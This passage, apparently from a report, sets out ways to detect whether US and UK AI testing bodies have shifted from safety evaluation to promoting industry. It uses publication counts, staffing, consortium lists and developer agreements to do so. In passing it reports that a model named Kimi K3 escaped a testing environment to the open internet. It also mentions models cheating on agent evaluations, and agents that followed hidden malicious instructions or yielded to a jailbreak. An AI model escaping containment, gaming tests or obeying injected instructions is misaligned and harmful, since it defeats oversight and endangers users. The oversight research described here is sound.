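The clearest recent case of mass departures from a government research body began with a relocation rather than dismissals. In August 2018, Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue announced that he would move the Economic Research Service, which studies farming, food and rural life, out of Washington, along with an agency that funds agricultural research. He chose the Kansas City area in June 2019, and staff had about a month to decide whether to move. By the department's count in July, 72 of the 171 research service employees with orders to move had agreed, and 99, or 58 percent, had refused or not replied.

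Perdue gave ordinary reasons for the move, including lower costs and being nearer to farmers. Many employees suspected that he wanted to punish economists whose findings had embarrassed the administration. Mick Mulvaney, then acting White House chief of staff, added to the suspicion by publicly welcoming the resignations as a way to shrink the government.

The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2022 that staffing and productivity fell sharply at both agencies after the move. The research service produced fewer of its main reports, and the funding agency took longer to process grants. Staffing and productivity had largely recovered about two years later, but most of the staff were new and had much less experience at their agencies than the people they replaced.

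The lasting change at the research service was a loss of experience, which neither headcount nor a departure rate records. A researcher who looked only at 2019 and 2020 might have concluded that the service was finished, and one who looked only at headcount in 2021 might have concluded that nothing had happened. Median tenure would have shown the loss, and it is easy to estimate from public profiles. The service kept its job of producing economic research, so the case is better evidence of damage than of conversion. But it shows how conversion could become easier, since new staff don't know how their predecessors did the work or which requests they refused.

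### Higher pay at AI companies

Skilled testers have a financial reason to leave, apart from any political one. A reposted federal advertisement, NIST's *Research EngineerScientist, Agent Security*, lists a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 for the center's Agent Security researchers in San Francisco. In London, AISI advertised the post of director at £100,000 to £162,500. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than this, often with shares as well, and they recruit from the same small group. A testing body would still lose staff to them every year even if its mission never changed.

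Asking where people went does not solve the problem. Someone who resigns over a change of mission will often go to an AI company too, because that is where the jobs are. Timing is more useful, especially with a comparison body that faces the same pull:

excess departures = (change in the US center's rate) − (change in the UK institute's rate)

Suppose the center's departure rate rose from 15 to 30 percent after a change of direction, while the UK institute's rose from 15 to 20 percent over the same period. The shared five-point rise would be the best estimate of the job market's effect, leaving the center with an excess of 10 percentage points. This comparison assumes that AI companies became equally attractive to both groups, which is doubtful when one group works in San Francisco, near the companies' main offices. It also assumes that the UK institute did not change direction itself.

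Exit interviews, resignation letters and testimony can help explain why some people left, though those who hope to work with the government again have reasons to be polite. The most convincing pattern would be evaluators leaving faster than other staff, in the middle of a presidential term and at a higher rate than at either NIST or the UK institute, with people from trade or communications replacing them. At the US center, the public record so far shows upheaval among directors and a new line to the White House, but no sign of that kind of replacement.

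## What the body publishes, and when it stops

Staff records show who works at a testing body, but its publications come closer to showing what those people do. The body may stop reporting on some risks or take up others, and it may publish less often or not at all. Topics are better evidence of purpose than the publication rate, but coding them takes longer and requires a good number of reports. The rate is easy to calculate, but a low rate has many possible causes.

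### Coding publications by risk

The coding sheet sorts items by function, and publications need a second set of codes for risk. The British founding paper supplies most of them: hacking, biological weapons, disinformation, weak safeguards, loss of control, and societal impacts such as bias. Another code covers subjects that aren't risks, such as a model's price. One report can have several codes, because testers often check hacking skills and biological safeguards in the same exercise.

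Two coders read each publication separately and answer yes or no for each risk. They should then calculate Cohen's kappa for each risk instead of once for the whole list, because simple agreement looks high for any risk that few publications cover. Suppose one coder marks four of 40 publications as covering bias and the other marks three, with two in common. They agree on 37 publications, or 92.5 percent. Chance alone would produce 84 percent agreement, so kappa is 0.085 divided by 0.16, or about 0.53. Coding rarely covered risks reliably is important because a body can drop them without many people noticing.

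It also takes many reports to show that a topic has gone. If a topic appears in a share *p* of reports, the chance that the next *n* reports all omit it by accident is:

chance of absence = (1 − p)ⁿ

A topic that used to appear in a quarter of reports has a 24 percent chance of being absent from the next five even if that rate hasn't changed. The chance falls below 5 percent only for a run of 11 reports, which would take the US center roughly three years to publish at its recent pace.

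### What the public lists contain

The US center has published seven assessments of particular models: two in 2024, two in 2025 and three in 2026 up to late November. The 2024 pair were the joint tests with the British institute. The five since the renaming in 2025 covered these subjects:

| Model | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Security weaknesses, censorship, performance, cost, adoption |
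| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | General capability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hacking, biological safeguards, agent hijacking, general capability |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | July 2026 | Hacking, safeguards against misuse for hacking |

Much of the space in CAISI's published evaluations goes to cost and general capability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* ranks that model against Chinese and American competitors, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek's model was more cost-efficient than an American one on five of seven benchmarks.

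The two July reports are closer to the original mission. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

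In September 2025 NIST warned that censorship in DeepSeek's models might pose risks to developers, consumers and national security, but the two July 2026 summaries do not mention censorship. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The administration had told the center in its AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". The omission is still poor evidence of conversion, because testing Chinese models for censorship was not among the goals of the 2024 strategic vision. Dropping it would, if anything, move the center back toward its original mission.

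The more important omission is loss of control. None of the five reports is mainly about it, although Khanna noted that Kimi K3 escaped a third-party testing environment in August and reached the open internet. The center's research blog does have a post on a related problem, models that cheat in agent evaluations.

Guidance has shifted from misuse toward measurement methods. According to NIST, the institute had issued two drafts of guidance for developers by January 2025, both on the risks of misuse. In 2026 the center's documents covered the statistical validity of evaluations and the monitoring of systems after release. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) returned to misuse in November, since "uplift" is the extra ability an AI system gives a person, including someone planning an attack.

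Any count from a public list needs checking against other sources. In early June 2026, NIST's news list left out the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation. In late November, the center's page still showed the GLM-5.2 report under news, although the Kimi K3 report had come out six days after it.

The UK institute's publications are harder to count by year because its reports, blog posts and tools appear in different places. Six of its better-known publications from 2026 are its May tests of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, a July study of open-weight models, the joint Kimi K3 report, international guidance on evaluation, technical guidance in October and a cyber report in December. Four of the six are mainly about hacking and none is about bias. This is consistent with Peter Kyle's 2025 announcement that the institute would not focus on bias, but it is weak additional evidence. If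 a quarter of the institute's reports were about bias, there would still be about an 18 percent chance that six picked at random included none of them, and alarming reports are more likely to become well known.

### Published reports and completed tests

The public lists cover a small part of the US center's testing. In May 2026 the center announced that it had completed more than 40 model evaluations, as the Miami Herald reported. It had published five assessments by then. The comparison between them is a useful indicator:

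publication ratio = evaluations published ÷ evaluations completed

For the US center, the ratio was at most about 12 percent. This figure is approximate because one report can cover several models and the center may count evaluations differently. But it means the center was keeping most of its results private before anyone reported an order to stop publishing.

The number of completed evaluations is the most useful figure to request, because it distinguishes secrecy from a decline in testing. If the center completed another 40 in the following year and published none, it would have kept testing without releasing the results, whereas a total of only five would mean that testing had declined.

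### Testing whether a silence is unusual

A small body will sometimes go months without publishing for no particular reason. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur at a steady average rate, gives the chance of such a gap. If a body used to publish λ reports a month, the chance of none in *k* months is:

P(no reports) = e^(−λk)

For example, a body that publishes eight reports a year averages 0.67 a month. Over five months, the expected number (λk) is 3.33 and the chance of publishing none is about 0.04, so a five-month silence probably has a cause other than chance.

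The US center's real counts give very different answers depending on the period and on what the researcher includes:

| What is counted | Earlier rate | Silence | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assessments, June 2025 to early June 2026 | 3 in 12 months | 1.25 months, June 9 to July 17, 2026 | 0.73 |
| Model assessments, June 2025 to July 23, 2026 | 5 in 13.7 months | 4 months, to November 24, 2026 | 0.23 |
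| All entries on NIST's list, mid-July 2024 to January 2025 | 10 in 6.5 months | 5 months, February to June 2025 | 0.0005 |

The center published so few assessments that the formula can barely detect a halt. At its earlier rate of five reports in 13.7 months, the gap that began on July 23 would have to last a little over eight months, until about the end of March 2027, before the chance of a gap that long fell below 5 percent. At the lower rate of three a year, it would have to last a full year. News reports and letters from Congress are much better evidence of the halt than the publication count.

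The most extreme result in the table comes from a publication gap that drew less attention. NIST's list has nothing between January 2025 and an entry about the AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July. There were ordinary reasons for a pause, since the institute had just lost its first director, a new president had taken office and NIST was expecting large cuts. The center published again that autumn, under a new name and with the new task of opposing foreign regulation. The gap was a sign of coming changes rather than an end to testing, but the formula can't distinguish between the two.

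The Poisson test also assumes that reports appear independently, and they often don't. The center published two in one week in July 2026. If a body's eight reports a year always came in pairs, it would publish on only four occasions a year, and the chance of five months without a report would rise from 0.04 to 0.19.

Choosing the silent period after looking at the data also raises the risk of mistaking a chance gap for a real change. A body that publishes eight reports a year produces 32 in four years, and each has a 4% chance of being followed by a gap of five months or more. A search of the whole record should therefore find about one such gap by chance. Counting from an outside event, such as a reported order, is safer.

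### The reported order to stop

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had directed the US center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those officials. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the report, the security reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected the center to keep testing internally and working with other agencies.

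President Trump had signed the executive order a week earlier. It calls for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It also creates a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well models can hack. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are responsible for setting this up. CISA has lost a third of its staff under this administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to Senator Budd's office.

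People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. If they are right, this is a clear case of layering, in which different agencies run a second testing process under different secrecy rules. The center could lose its role as the public's main source of test results without anyone changing its instructions.

Members of both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, argued that open findings help outside researchers and asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". On August 3, five Democratic senators asked for the standards and legal authorities behind the government's restrictions on AI models, and about the center's role in them. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models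 on undisclosed security grounds. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after private negotiations. Outsiders had no published assessment with which to judge the decision to impose the restrictions or the decision to lift them.

Ten days after the senators, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify blocking the center's reports. Khanna also asked about the center's reported removal of documents on its testing agreements with companies, and asked for answers by September 1.

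The halt was not complete. CAISI released reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, more than a month after the reported order. Both came out quickly. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8 and came out nine days later, and the Kimi K3 results appeared a week after the model did. Either the order did not cover these reports or somebody approved them. In November, ABC News said the center had "stopped publishing its research." That is accurate for recent model assessments but too broad for the center's work as a whole, since the draft on uplift appeared later that month.

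### The unpublished testing framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the voluntary testing framework that the executive order called for. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics, or the date when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) observed that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI while many of its details stayed confidential. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

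By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The group alleged that the framework might conceal corruption and political manipulation of AI (Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government at first responded quickly, handing over 132 pages, but the AI commentator Gary Marcus wrote that these had revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

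The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents. By early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* had reported the refusal and a letter from Cairncross's office explaining the administration's position.

This secrecy is better evidence about the administration than about the center's mission, because the White House controls the framework and the center is one of several participants. A government can have good reasons to hide test questions, since a developer who knows them can train a model to pass. It is harder to see why the start date or the list of responsible officials would need to be secret too.

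### The UK institute kept publishing

The British institute, AISI, faced the same models and dangers in 2026 and continued to publish. Its July study covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered likely to be the most capable open-weight models at hacking when they were released. AISI tested them on narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and on longer attacks against simulated networks. That month, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented the first guidance document from a network of ten members, including the United States. According to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), the October guidance dealt with gaps in testing that appear while companies train and evaluate new models.

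The joint Kimi K3 report is the most useful example because it also included results for American models. According to NIST, the most capable closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters, had completed the same simulated attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers disclosed that they had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards and that the network had no active defenders.

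A success rate lets readers judge how dangerous a model is without showing them how to repeat the attack, which weakens the security argument for stopping publication completely. The UK institute and the US center have both put their names to such results, so testers can study severe risks and still report on them.

### What the silence could mean

If officials converted the body to promoting American models, it would have good reason to keep publishing, because it cannot advertise them in private. It would be more likely to stop publishing if officials wanted to protect companies from unwelcome findings, or to turn a public source of information into a private adviser to the White House.

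Publishing little is also consistent with the original institute's work, which already included national security testing through NIST's 2024 taskforce. Models have since become much better at hacking. If the center's staff now spend more time on tests that could reveal weaknesses in American infrastructure, they may be doing more of what the founders wanted while having less they can safely publish.

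The July reports fit either reading. A government interested in promotion would want to release results in which Chinese models trail American ones. But both reports covered models that anyone could already download and test, or soon could, so secrecy would have protected very little. There is more reason to keep results secret for an unreleased model, because the developer shares it voluntarily and the results may describe dangers that nobody else can yet exploit.

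The reported halt is weak evidence of conversion, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2 to 1.5. For example, the ratio would be about 1.3 if officials who had converted the center would halt its reports 60 percent of the time, and officials who had not converted it would still halt them 45 percent of the time because of security fears. The halt and the change in reporting lines are also not fully independent evidence, because Cairncross was involved in both.

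### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Confidential reporting to legislators would help most. The five senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, and Congress could make that a regular arrangement. The public part could give the number of completed evaluations, the risks they covered and the agencies that received the results, and the annex could give the findings. If the center were still doing its original job, the number of safety tests should hold steady or rise. If an administration refused to give even the totals in a closed session, its claim that it was only protecting sensitive details would be much weaker.

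The topics on which the center stops publishing can also help show why it stopped. If the reason is security, it would withhold results on hacking and biological weapons but still publish on statistics, monitoring and other subjects of little value to an attacker. The guidance it has published since June fits this pattern. If the aim is to protect companies, it would withhold embarrassing results even if they aren't sensitive, such as a finding that a popular product gives unreliable answers. A committee with access to both published and unpublished results could check whether the published ones were consistently more favorable to American developers.

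Later disclosure offers a slower test of the secrecy explanation. A finding about a model's hacking skills becomes less sensitive once companies have fixed the weaknesses the model exploited or better models are on sale. The UK institute's July study included results from internal tests in 2025, so publishing after about a year is practical. The Commerce Department could set a date to review each withheld assessment. If the center then released a series of serious evaluations from 2026, the secrecy explanation would look right.

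The lawsuit may produce evidence sooner, because agencies in these cases usually have to list the documents they are withholding and give a legal ground for each. A list of mostly classified test results would support the security explanation, while a list of mostly internal discussions about how companies might react would support the critics.

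## Partner lists and testing agreements

A testing body that publishes few results still has to work with outsiders, and it usually announces who they are. Its partners can show whom it serves, learns from and has to keep satisfied. The US center's findings go to security agencies, research groups share private test questions with it, and AI companies can withdraw its early access to their models. A change in any of these groups could indicate mission conversion, although a list of names rarely shows what each partner does.

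### Sector shares and overlap

Two simple measures describe how a partner list has changed:

sector share = partners from one sector ÷ all partners

overlap = partners on both lists ÷ partners on either list

Suppose a body had 200 members before a change and 150 after it, with 100 in common. The two lists contain 250 different members (200 + 150 − 100), so the overlap is 100/250, or 0.4. The score ranges from 0 for lists with no shared members to 1 for identical lists.

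The overlap between two lists of unequal length can't reach 1. Even if all 150 later members had come from the original 200, it would be only 0.75. Researchers should also report how many members left (here 100) and how many joined (50). They should report sector shares too, because swapping 50 universities for 50 others would lower the overlap without changing the kind of partners a body has.

### Who joined and left the consortium

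NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium alongside the US center to bring outside organizations into its work on measuring AI. Members sign a cooperative research agreement and contribute expertise, data, models or facilities. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and called for new members.

The founding list, which NIST (2024) published that February, has 222 organizations after duplicates are removed. The list that NIST updated on October 20, 2026 has 187. The two lists share 132 of the 277 organizations that appear on at least one of them, an overlap of 0.48. Ninety founding members are no longer listed, and 55 organizations are new.

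| Sector | Share in February 2024 | Share in October 2026 | Founding members still listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, trade associations and public bodies | 61% | 61% | 59% |
| Universities | 16% | 22% | 78% |
| Nonprofits | 23% | 17% | 49% |

These shares are approximate because some members fit two sectors. Companies alone make up about half of both lists, so industry has not displaced the other sectors. The main change is that about half of the nonprofits are no longer listed, while most of the universities remain.

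Defense contractors and civil society groups have both joined and left the list, so a selective choice of names could make the changes look like a takeover by the defense industry. The departures include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the research institute Data & Society, the civil rights group UnidosUS, Bank of America, Visa, Pfizer, and the defense contractors Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC. The newcomers include Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Elon Musk's xAI, Black in AI, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Northrop Grumman and Palantir, which also do defense work, were founding members. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which all study dangerous behavior in AI models, are still on the list.

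It is also unclear when organizations joined or left. NIST counted more than 290 members in March 2026, so the list shrank by over 100 names in seven months. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, and the October list may leave out organizations that refused or had not yet signed. Some of the 55 newcomers may have joined long before the renaming. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a labor group missing from the current list, was only a provisional member in 2024 and may never have become a full member.

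Membership is also a poor measure of activity. In July 2026 NIST expected the consortium's work to resume "in earnest" the following month, which suggests it had been doing little when its list was at its longest. An organization can also work with the center without being on the list. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing engineered pandemics, is absent from the October list, but in March NIST named it among the center's partners for sharing benchmarks and data.

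An overlap of 0.48 is therefore almost no evidence of conversion. It would be more informative if compared with the overlap for a similar NIST consortium whose mission had not changed, because membership also changes when companies merge, small nonprofits close, and the staff who handled the membership leave.

### The consortium's old and new tasks

The founding charter, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), set nine tasks for the consortium. The renamed consortium has six task groups, whose work partly overlaps with those tasks.

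| Task in 2023 | Closest task group in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidelines and methods to help industry standards develop | Early drafts of testing standards; templates for documenting data, models and tests |
| Benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm | Evaluation methods; chemical and biological security |
| Secure development of generative AI | Partly covered by a group on the weaknesses of language models |
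| Testing environments | None |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) and privacy-preserving machine learning | Partly covered by the group on language models |
| Authenticating digital content | None |
| Workforce skills | None |
| How people and society interact with AI | Partly covered by a group on assessing AI's risks and impacts |
| Dependencies among the organizations that build and use AI | None |

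The gaps may be temporary, because NIST expects the work to broaden. The language model group has the clearest new purpose. It will work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST says the goal is "confident, effective use" of these models in intelligence analysis. This work is coded as mostly evaluation and research, with a security agency as its audience.

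The consortium's stated aims have changed more than its tasks. NIST now wants it to concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and to promote the use of American AI, but none of its six groups is mainly about promotion. A researcher would therefore report a new purpose or a narrower version of the old one depending on whether they coded only the aims or only the groups.

NIST has also cut the areas of expertise it seeks in members from 17 in the 2023 charter to 11 in the current call for applicants. It dropped AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, and added security vulnerabilities. The call also uses "super intelligence" throughout, in line with the government-wide order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The seven deletions are more informative than the new wording, because a change of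 terms alone would have kept "super intelligence safety" on the list.

A less visible change is that the consortium has become less open. In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Now NIST promises the complete list of activities only to members, and the amended agreement limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to a set statement. Members who want to publish an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance. Agencies often control how partners use their name, and part of the statement is meant to stop companies from claiming a government endorsement. But the rule restricts much more than claims of endorsement, and it could stop the people best placed to notice conversion from describing it.

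NIST announced the new scope openly. It also changed the charter's legal basis from President Biden's order to a 2020 AI law, a 2025 order by President Trump and the administration's AI Action Plan (NIST, 2026). These changes fit Hacker's category of open revision better than hidden conversion. Some of the evidence also concerns NIST as a whole rather than the US center. For example, the group on risks and impacts supports a program that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs.

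### Agreements with AI developers

The center's agreements with developers bear more directly on its mission, because they govern its access to unreleased models. It signed the first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and announced three more on May 5, 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the later three, says the center renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identified those earlier partnerships as the 2024 agreements.

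The first announcement, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, allows a comparison of the main terms:

| Term | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on capabilities and safety risks, and on ways to reduce those risks | Assessing capabilities and national security risks, improving security and understanding international AI competition |
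| Access | Major new models before and after release | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Feedback to developers | Possible safety improvements, in collaboration with the UK institute | Voluntary product improvements |
| Other participants | The UK institute | Evaluators from across the US government, including in classified settings |
| Right to publish results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

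The access terms are evidence against conversion, because a body that existed mainly to praise American products would have little use for them. They let testers work with models whose safeguards have been removed, so testers can measure dangerous abilities that may not show in the public version because it refuses the request. NIST also said in March that its agreements with developers waive the terms of service that would otherwise forbid testers from trying to break a model's safeguards.

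However, the purpose has narrowed. In 2024 NIST spoke of "a range of risk areas", and in 2026 it spoke mainly of national security. It also added a new purpose, understanding international competition, which could serve safety or promotion depending on what officials do with the results. These changes are not fully independent of the evidence from official wording, because NIST attributes the new terms to the same directives that produced the center's 2025 mission statement.

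The terms on publication matter most and are the hardest to check. NIST describes "confidential sharing" of results as a feature of the agreements, for improving safeguards and testing methods. Confidentiality is reasonable while a developer is fixing a weakness, but it matters whether the center may publish afterward and whether the company can stop it. The center published its 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so the early agreements did not prevent publication altogether. Since the center was renamed in 2025, every model it has singled out for a published assessment has been Chinese, and it could download those models without an agreement. The new terms may forbid reports on American models, or officials may be choosing not to publish them.

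Expanding its testing agreements from two developers to five gives the center early access to models from three more of the companies most likely to build dangerous ones, access that its original mission required. Counting agreements would therefore be a misleading way to detect mission conversion in this case, even though the increase looks like growing closeness to industry. The center's dependence on the companies is still a real concern because they take part voluntarily, but this was also true when there were only two.

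The White House has also dealt with developers directly. In September 2026 Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. If such pacts became the main way to share information about models, the center could lose influence through layering, even with all five of its agreements still in force.

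### Security agencies as partners

Links with security agencies are a poor sign of conversion because the center has had them from the start. When NIST announced the institute in November 2023, it planned to work with other US agencies on evaluating AI's capabilities and risks. One goal NIST listed in March 2026 for the center's national security taskforce is to pass findings to security agencies for use in their own work.

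The center's role matters more than the number of agencies it works with. It leads the taskforce, but under the June 2026 executive order the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", which developers are asked to share early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the same official set and apply the standard with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to these models. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose a partner for its expertise, its need for protection or its political connections.

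The Federation is on both consortium lists. Its critique suggests that members can still publicly challenge the government's AI policy, at least when they are not writing about the consortium.

### Britain's agreements and the international network

The UK institute also relies on voluntary access, so the terms of its agreements matter as much as those of the American ones. But other parts of the British government have made some of the country's agreements with AI companies. The press release that announced the institute's new name in February 2025 also announced a partnership with Anthropic, but the government's Sovereign AI Unit arranged that partnership, which concerned the opportunities of AI. Coding it as the institute's agreement would produce a false positive for promotion.

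The 2024 partnership between the UK institute and NIST's center has outlasted both renamings. NIST listed the institute among the center's partners in March 2026, and the two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. NIST's May announcement did not mention the institute, but joint work is better evidence of an active partnership than a mention in a press release.

Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes from its start in November 2024 until December 2025. The network started with ten members and still had ten in July 2026. If they are the same ten, the overlap is 1.0, even though the name no longer includes "safety". The new name describes a method instead of a goal, which may make it easier for governments that disagree about AI safety to keep working together.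 The network's July guidance on evaluation fits either name.

### Terms that would be stronger evidence

The consortium's new aims and the renegotiated agreements together have a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5 for mission conversion. A government that had converted the center would probably write such terms, but so would one that had only put national security first. The membership lists and the network's new name add almost no further evidence.

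Some contract terms would be much stronger evidence of mission conversion, such as a company's right to block publication even after fixing the problem, a ban on testing for a risk named in the 2024 strategic vision, or a promise that the center would help sell the models it tests. Congress could ask for the 2024 agreements and the renegotiated versions side by side, with trade secrets removed. Comparing their purpose and publication clauses would take an afternoon and reveal more than another year of membership lists.

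## The share of work spent on evaluation and on promotion

Contracts limit what a testing body may do, but its purpose depends more on how its staff spend their time. If most of the time once spent looking for dangers in AI models now goes to helping domestic companies sell them, officials have converted the body, whatever its name or budget. Outsiders can't measure this shift directly because they see finished reports and announcements but not timesheets.

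### Five categories of work

The coding sheet from the founding documents sorts items of every kind, from speeches to budget lines, but staff time needs a slightly different set of categories.

| Category | Decision rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Staff measure what a particular model can do or how well its safeguards hold, mainly for governments or the public | Testing whether a model can attack a simulated network |
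| Safety research | Staff develop a method or finding that applies to many models | Building a tool that searches test records for cheating |
| Standards and guidance | Staff write documents for outside organizations to follow | Drafting advice on monitoring models after release |
| Services to industry | Staff produce a result mainly for one company | Finding flaws in a product so that its maker can fix them |
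| Promotion | Staff would have no reason to do the work if it could not help domestic companies | Lobbying against a foreign rule on American AI |

The coder should check for promotion first, because promotion can take the form of any other kind of work. Meetings and agreements belong with the work they support, so exchange of information has no row of its own.

Serving industry can be consistent with the original mission. Under the 2024 agreements, the US center already planned to give developers safety feedback. An increase in this work would suggest mission conversion if staff had moved from reducing dangers to improving products.

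Only the body's own staff time should count. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST program that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere, but a different NIST division runs it, so it adds nothing to the center's evaluation share. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, in October through a partnership with the center. The center should get credit only for the hours its own staff spent on DualChem.

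### Work that serves two purposes

Work on standards is hard to code as either evaluation or promotion because a secure product is also easier to sell. NIST describes a 2026 initiative on AI agents as a way to ensure that people adopt agents with confidence and that agents act securely for their users and work with one another. When the center asked for public comments on agent security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied with *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), whose title joins the two aims. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, likewise treats standards leadership and export promotion as parts of one Commerce Department agenda.

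As with other mixed items, the coder should go by what the staff did. Writing and testing a technical requirement is standards work if a foreign company could meet it on equal terms. Persuading other governments to adopt the requirement because American products already comply is promotion. If staff spend 1,000 hours on the first task and 200 on the second, the coder should record both figures.

An evaluation of a foreign rival's model can also serve as trade advocacy. The clearest example is the US center's September 2025 report on the Chinese company DeepSeek. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted American AI, saying the report showed that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

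The testing behind it was substantial, though, and the results would concern a safety tester in any country. Staff compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, the same model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

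Other parts of the report are closer to market research. Staff found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. The download figure can count as evaluation, because a security agency would want to know how quickly a vulnerable model was spreading. The price comparison is harder to justify on safety grounds, and should count as promotion unless staff connected it to misuse in their notes, for example by estimating what an attacker would pay.

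Under this coding, the DeepSeek report is mostly evaluation, though a minister used it for promotion. The coding would change if staff had chosen the tests to produce the minister's conclusion. A researcher can check whether staff fixed the list of tests in advance, ran every model under comparable conditions and reported results that favored DeepSeek.

### Measuring the change

Once the hours are in categories, a single number can describe how far the mix has moved:

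index of change = ½ × Σ |later share − earlier share|

The sum covers all the categories. It is halved to avoid double counting, since every point one category loses is gained by another. The index is 0 if no category's share has changed and 100 points if the two periods have no category in common.

Suppose a testing body has the following invented shares, with no services to industry in either period:

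| Category | Earlier share | Later share | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Safety research | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Standards and guidance | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Promotion | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **80** |

Half of 80 is 40, so the body has moved 40 of every 100 hours to a different kind of work.

The index doesn't show where the work moved. In this example, only 20 of the 40 points went to promotion. The other 20 went to standards, which the US center's founders wanted it to work on. A body that moved 40 points from evaluation to safety research would have the same index without any mission conversion. The promotion share should therefore always appear beside the index.

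The result also depends on how finely the coder divides the work. Combining evaluation, research and standards into one "original mission" category, whose share falls from 95 to 75, lowers the index to 20. Neither figure is wrong, but comparisons between bodies or periods need the same categories.

### Why hours matter more than items

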